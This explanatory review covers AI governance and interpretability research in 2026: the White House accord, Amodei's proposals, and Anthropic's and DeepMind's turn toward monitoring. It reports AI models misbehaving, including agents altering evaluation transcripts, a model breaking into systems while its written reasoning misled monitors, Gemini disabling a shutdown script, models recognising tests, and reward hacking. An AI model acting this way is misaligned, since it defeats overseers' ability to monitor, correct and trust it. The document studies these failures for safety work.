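Public offices, for example, rely on the fact that writing to them takes effort, and AI removes much of that effort. Suppose a planning office gets 40 objections a month and spends half an hour on each, or 20 hours in all. If AI assistants help residents send 2,000, the office needs 1,000 hours, about the monthly work of six full-time staff. The office can no longer do its job, even though every assistant has done what its user wanted and every objection may be honest.

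Großmann also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution, the company's written principles for Claude. Groups of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose", meaning that it doesn't carry over from the parts to the whole. This resembles the system-safety argument that safe parts don't make a safe system. But Großmann concedes that none of the studies shows that the individual models were perfectly aligned, so some of the harm may have come from flaws in those models.

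One reason given for the claim that human values provide no fixed target is what Großmann calls "performative target shift", in which AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. People who get used to AI that acts on its own may come to approve of behaviour they would have rejected before. One proposed answer is to align AI with principles chosen by a fair process, but Großmann replies that someone still has to define a fair process. That is true, but regulators face the same difficulty, and constant exposure to AI could shift voters' values as easily as users' values. Disagreement about values is therefore a poor reason to prefer institutions to alignment.

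Großmann also defends using worst-case complexity results to show that nobody can guarantee alignment, arguing that a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. This defence works against anyone who promises such a guarantee, but not against a company that wants fewer failures. Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour.

Großmann replies that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in ten million conversations and has a billion conversations a day, it fails 100 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether it gives 100 people a bad recipe or helps 100 people make a weapon. A lower failure rate helps in either case, so the argument supports further work on alignment as well as having people ready to deal with the failures.

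Großmann concludes that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures, and that societies shouldn't delay those measures while waiting for a solution that may never come. This conclusion is milder than the paper's title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, and Byrnes could accept nearly all of what it recommends.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI, which the administration calls "Super Intelligence". The accord has four layers: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and oversight by company boards. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more critically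 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now promised:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
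| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

All five are voluntary. None sets a deadline for the auditors, gives them or the internal team power to stop a test or a launch, or requires a company to publish what the auditors find. OpenAI already had staff who received warnings in June 2026, so another monitoring team would have helped only if it had judged the warnings better or could have stopped the test.

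The auditors' incentives are also doubtful, because the companies choose and presumably pay them. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted outsiders to lead testing because a developer may prefer not to find certain problems. Still, an auditor would bring outside scrutiny to companies that have mostly checked themselves, and a board committee would at least have to look at the results.

The controls themselves support Byrnes's argument, because the new institutions will depend on technical work that is still unfinished. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor can't check that without a test that reveals how a model behaves when it thinks nobody will stop it. One set of Anthropic's monitors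 would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning misled them.

Of Casper's priorities, the accord advances accountability somewhat, but none of its five dated commitments addresses disaster preparedness. Progress on government capacity has been mixed. A June executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It also asked them to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

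But Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out that the order gave no role to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models for safety since the Biden administration. So the government was adding expertise in one area while bypassing people who already had some.

### Amodei's proposals and what the law requires

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes much more than the accord. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing of leading developers, place evaluators inside their companies, and let the government block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

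These proposals come from the man Byrnes had cited as a possible example of someone who relied on technical alignment. They would give outsiders real authority, which Casper wanted and the accord lacks. Casper might still distrust them because they come from the head of an AI company, and compliance would cost a small competitor relatively more than Anthropic. The waiting period is harder to explain by self-interest, because it would do the most to slow the companies with the strongest models.

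The proposal also addresses a problem Krueger raised. A careful organisation takes weeks to discuss its results, while AI systems left to improve themselves would act in milliseconds, so any company that pauses for discussion will fall behind one that doesn't. A law could impose the same delay on every company it covers, though it couldn't bind a developer in another country.

For now this is only a proposal. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation has largely stalled, though Democratic leaders have called for a bill and their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

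Most of the rules that do bind companies are narrower or come from elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems, including transparency requirements (CGTN, 2026). In the United States, the state laws on companion chatbots and the attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's directors, both described earlier, are also binding.

State laws may not be secure either. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*. A company that misses the accord's December deadline will face embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord itself.

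## Anthropic's interpretability team changes its aim

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, who will have to distinguish a trustworthy model from one that behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Many alignment researchers hoped that interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally, would eventually make this possible. It became one of the field's largest subjects, with many more conference papers than monitoring. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that would improve safety sooner, including monitoring.

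### The hope of a full explanation

A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer until it can produce the next word. Anyone who has the model can see every number, but that doesn't tell them what the numbers mean. *The Story So Far* says that developers grow a model by training it on data, and end up with a working system without knowing how it works. Interpretability researchers wanted to reverse-engineer the model so that they might, for example, find the parts responsible for dishonesty and redesign them.

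Chris Olah, whose team at OpenAI published an early statement of this programme, wanted machine learning to seek understanding first, as the natural sciences do (*Zoom In*). He had noticed that networks with different designs and training data often develop the same internal parts. If that held generally, researchers could apply what they learned about one model to the next. An Anthropic brochure copied by Longterm Wiki says that nobody understands how large language models work and calls this "a fundamental problem for AI safety".

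A full explanation of a network could reveal dangers that testing misses. A test covers only the situations that testers think of, and a model with a bad hidden goal could pass all of them. If researchers could read the network like a computer program, they could look for the goal itself and work out what would trigger it. Trying to develop such a method is solution-seeking research, because a reliable one could settle whether a model's own aims made it unsafe to use.

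Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain one reason why it is so hard to fully account for how a network works. A network holds more concepts than it has room to store separately, so the concepts overlap. This overlap creates strong connections between concepts that never occur together, and a researcher may mistake these for part of the network's reasoning. Turner and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, were studying this problem in a single-layer model in August 2026, so a complete account of Claude is a long way off.

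### What the team announced

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact, which has proved difficult. Over the past year, the team has given more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, so most of the change happened before the announcement. The team has not given up basic science, as it is also starting research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

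Lindsey gives several reasons:

- Safety staff already need interpretability to explain misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model.
- Reading what a model writes may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
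- Investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the last reason. METR's investigators relied on transcripts, and Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they found agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. The investigators also couldn't question the main model afterwards, because OpenAI said that even its own researchers no longer had access to it. A record of the model's activations would have given them evidence that was probably much harder for the agents to edit.

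### Turning activations into text

Lindsey reports more success in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic published one such tool in May 2026, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from copies of the model they wanted to study:

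1. They ran text through the original model and recorded its activations at one layer.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, received a single activation and wrote a short description of it, without seeing the text it came from.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, read only the description and tried to recreate the activation.
4. Training rewarded the verbaliser when the recreated activation was close to the original, and taught the reconstructor to do its part better.

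The method is like having a witness describe a face to a police artist. If the drawing looks like the suspect, the description must have been informative, even though nobody had a correct description to compare it with.

The score for a reconstruction is 1 − E/E₀, where E is its average squared error and E₀ is the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. Nobody knows whether the unexplained part includes the thought an investigator is looking for.

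The two copies could also have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this less likely by first training both on readable summaries. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing their order and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also checked whether the descriptions matched anything the model used. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the tool's description suggested that the model was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time, so the description had captured part of the plan, but evidently not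 all of it.

The tool has already helped with maintenance. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model started writing in it, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

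Interpretability may also show when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, although Claude never mentioned it. The signs also appeared on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of the real conversations Anthropic checked. These percentages are rough, but they matter for tests that can block a launch, because good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested.

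### Why the tools are not a primary line of defence

The tool makes things up. In the rabbit example, it quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. Readers can catch that mistake by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than details, and they trust a claim more if it recurs over several neighbouring words. But the verbaliser is a language model, so it may add plausible guesses to its description of the activation. A model may also hold information that it can't express in words.

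The tool can also miss things when researchers run it on only part of a transcript. It writes hundreds of words for each activation, so running it on every part of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) is impractical. In the study of suspected tests, researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response. If a model's suspicion shows in only 20 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 will miss all 20 about 82% of the time. Something like this seems to have happened in a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, where the tool detected suspicion less often than Claude expressed it in its written reasoning.

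Anthropic also tested the tool in an auditing game. An automated auditor had to find a model's hidden motive, which was to exploit known flaws in the reward models used in training. The auditor found the motive in under 3% of attempts without the tool and in 12% to 15% with it, so it still usually failed. When auditors could search the training documents that had given the model this motive, an ordinary text search often found it almost immediately, and the tool added nothing. Keeping good records of training data may therefore be as useful as a sophisticated way of reading activations, at least when the cause is in the data.

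In May, Anthropic considered this tool too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey said the team did not yet think these tools were reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the published results support that caution.

An unreliable monitor can still be useful if it catches what other monitors miss. For example, Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning would have misled some of Anthropic's monitors about its break-in. Reading the model's activations might have revealed doubts it never wrote down. But if the model had convinced itself that it was in a simulation, its activations might have shown the same belief.

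### Google DeepMind's earlier move

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". Nanda, who leads the team, had once shared the more ambitious hope. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him, Nanda thinks this vision is "probably dead".

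The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into components that ideally each represent one concept. Researchers had judged these tools largely by how accurately the components rebuilt the activations, but a better score didn't show that a tool was useful. For instance, the DeepMind team had expected detectors made from the components to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Nanda and colleagues now recommend choosing a measurable task on current models that stands in for a future problem, and trying the simplest method first.

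One of their examples didn't require looking inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like resistance to human control. The team read Gemini's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied.

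In another example, Lindsey's team at Anthropic used interpretability to make a safety test more informative without fully explaining the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it was also good at recognising tests. When the researchers weakened the internal signal associated with that recognition, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%.

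### Higher standing or a failed goal?

The two announcements could mean that alignment researchers have come to value operational safety work more. Lindsey's reasons support this, since most of them concern problems that Anthropic's safety staff already have. Anthropic has also started using the tools, and it has good reason to want more monitoring after a year in which Claude broke into real systems and OpenAI's agents did the same while their reasoning monitor was not running.

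A less flattering explanation is that full understanding proved too hard and time began to look short. Nanda and colleagues give both reasons, saying that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach and that AGI may be fairly close. They answer the charge of giving up with "Maybe?" and accept that they are giving up in a strictly technical sense. But they think AGI can go well without a complete explanation of the network, which breaks with the idea that safety depends on one decisive solution.

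Difficulty is probably the better explanation for why both teams left the old goal, while the incidents of 2026 help explain why Anthropic's team chose monitoring and investigations. If full explanation had been going well, neither team would probably have dropped it to run better monitors. DeepMind's change is also less operational than it first appears. Nanda and colleagues use present-day tasks mainly to measure progress towards future safety, and they distinguish this from applied work such as monitoring today's misuse.

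The gains are also uneven across the kinds of work that critics say alignment research neglects. Monitoring and incident investigations benefit directly, but neither announcement does much for a user in distress or an employee who needs the authority to stop a test. The researchers have moved towards the operational problems that best suit their existing skills. That is a sensible way to choose projects, but other people will have to do the rest of the work.

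### Whether 18 months is too short

Some people think the change has gone too far. In a comment on DeepMind's announcement, one critic argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. The critic complained that "whole swathes of the field" were not even trying to do work that could solve misalignment. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many researchers believe these can substantially reduce the risk. Soares had made much the same complaint in 2022, so the critic's complaint is weak evidence that attitudes have changed.

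*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more narrowly that research judged by practical results will crowd out research that produces understanding. It argues that natural language autoencoders provide neither, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. This seems too harsh, given that the tool helped find faulty training data. But the warning about crowding out is reasonable, because a team that needs results within 18 months may drop a slow method before learning whether it works.

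The history of Anthropic's tool partly supports the critics. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, more than two years before Anthropic published a working version. An 18-month limit might have ruled out the design. But it could have failed with the models of 2023, in which case the delay did little harm.

Older research also provides ways to check the new tools. In one test, Opus 4.6 received a deliberately wrong answer of 492 from a calculator and reported the correct 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this with attribution graphs, an earlier technique for tracing which internal components influenced an answer. If nobody keeps improving these techniques, later teams will have fewer ways to detect when a fluent description is wrong.

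But long-term work has not stopped. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers had been too pessimistic about individual neurons, the basic units of a network, which are usually thought to mix unrelated concepts. The essay drew both praise and scepticism from other AI researchers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in this work while OpenAI was discussing whether to acquire Goodfire or partner with it.

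Understanding single neurons is still far from understanding a network, because behaviour depends on how a great many neurons work together. But the idea is already producing practical results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellows programme, describes using single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, though usually worse than detectors trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A company relying on one of those methods as a safeguard would want to know that before launching its model.

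Goodfire does both kinds of work too. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes inexpensive detectors that read a model's activations and flag cheating as it happens. So a team can work on both understanding models and monitoring them, but it has to decide how many people to assign to each.

Judging by the available numbers, the field as a whole had not overcorrected by 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. That is roughly 5% to 10% of the 600 or so people in technical AI safety, a total taken from the separate estimate given earlier. Nanda and colleagues think curiosity-driven research attracts more people than its value justifies, but agree that some of the field should continue with it. Two prominent teams have now moved in the same direction, and the danger is that students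 and funders may follow them. Anthropic could limit the risk to its own research by keeping a stated share of its interpretability staff on questions with no deadline and publishing that share each year.
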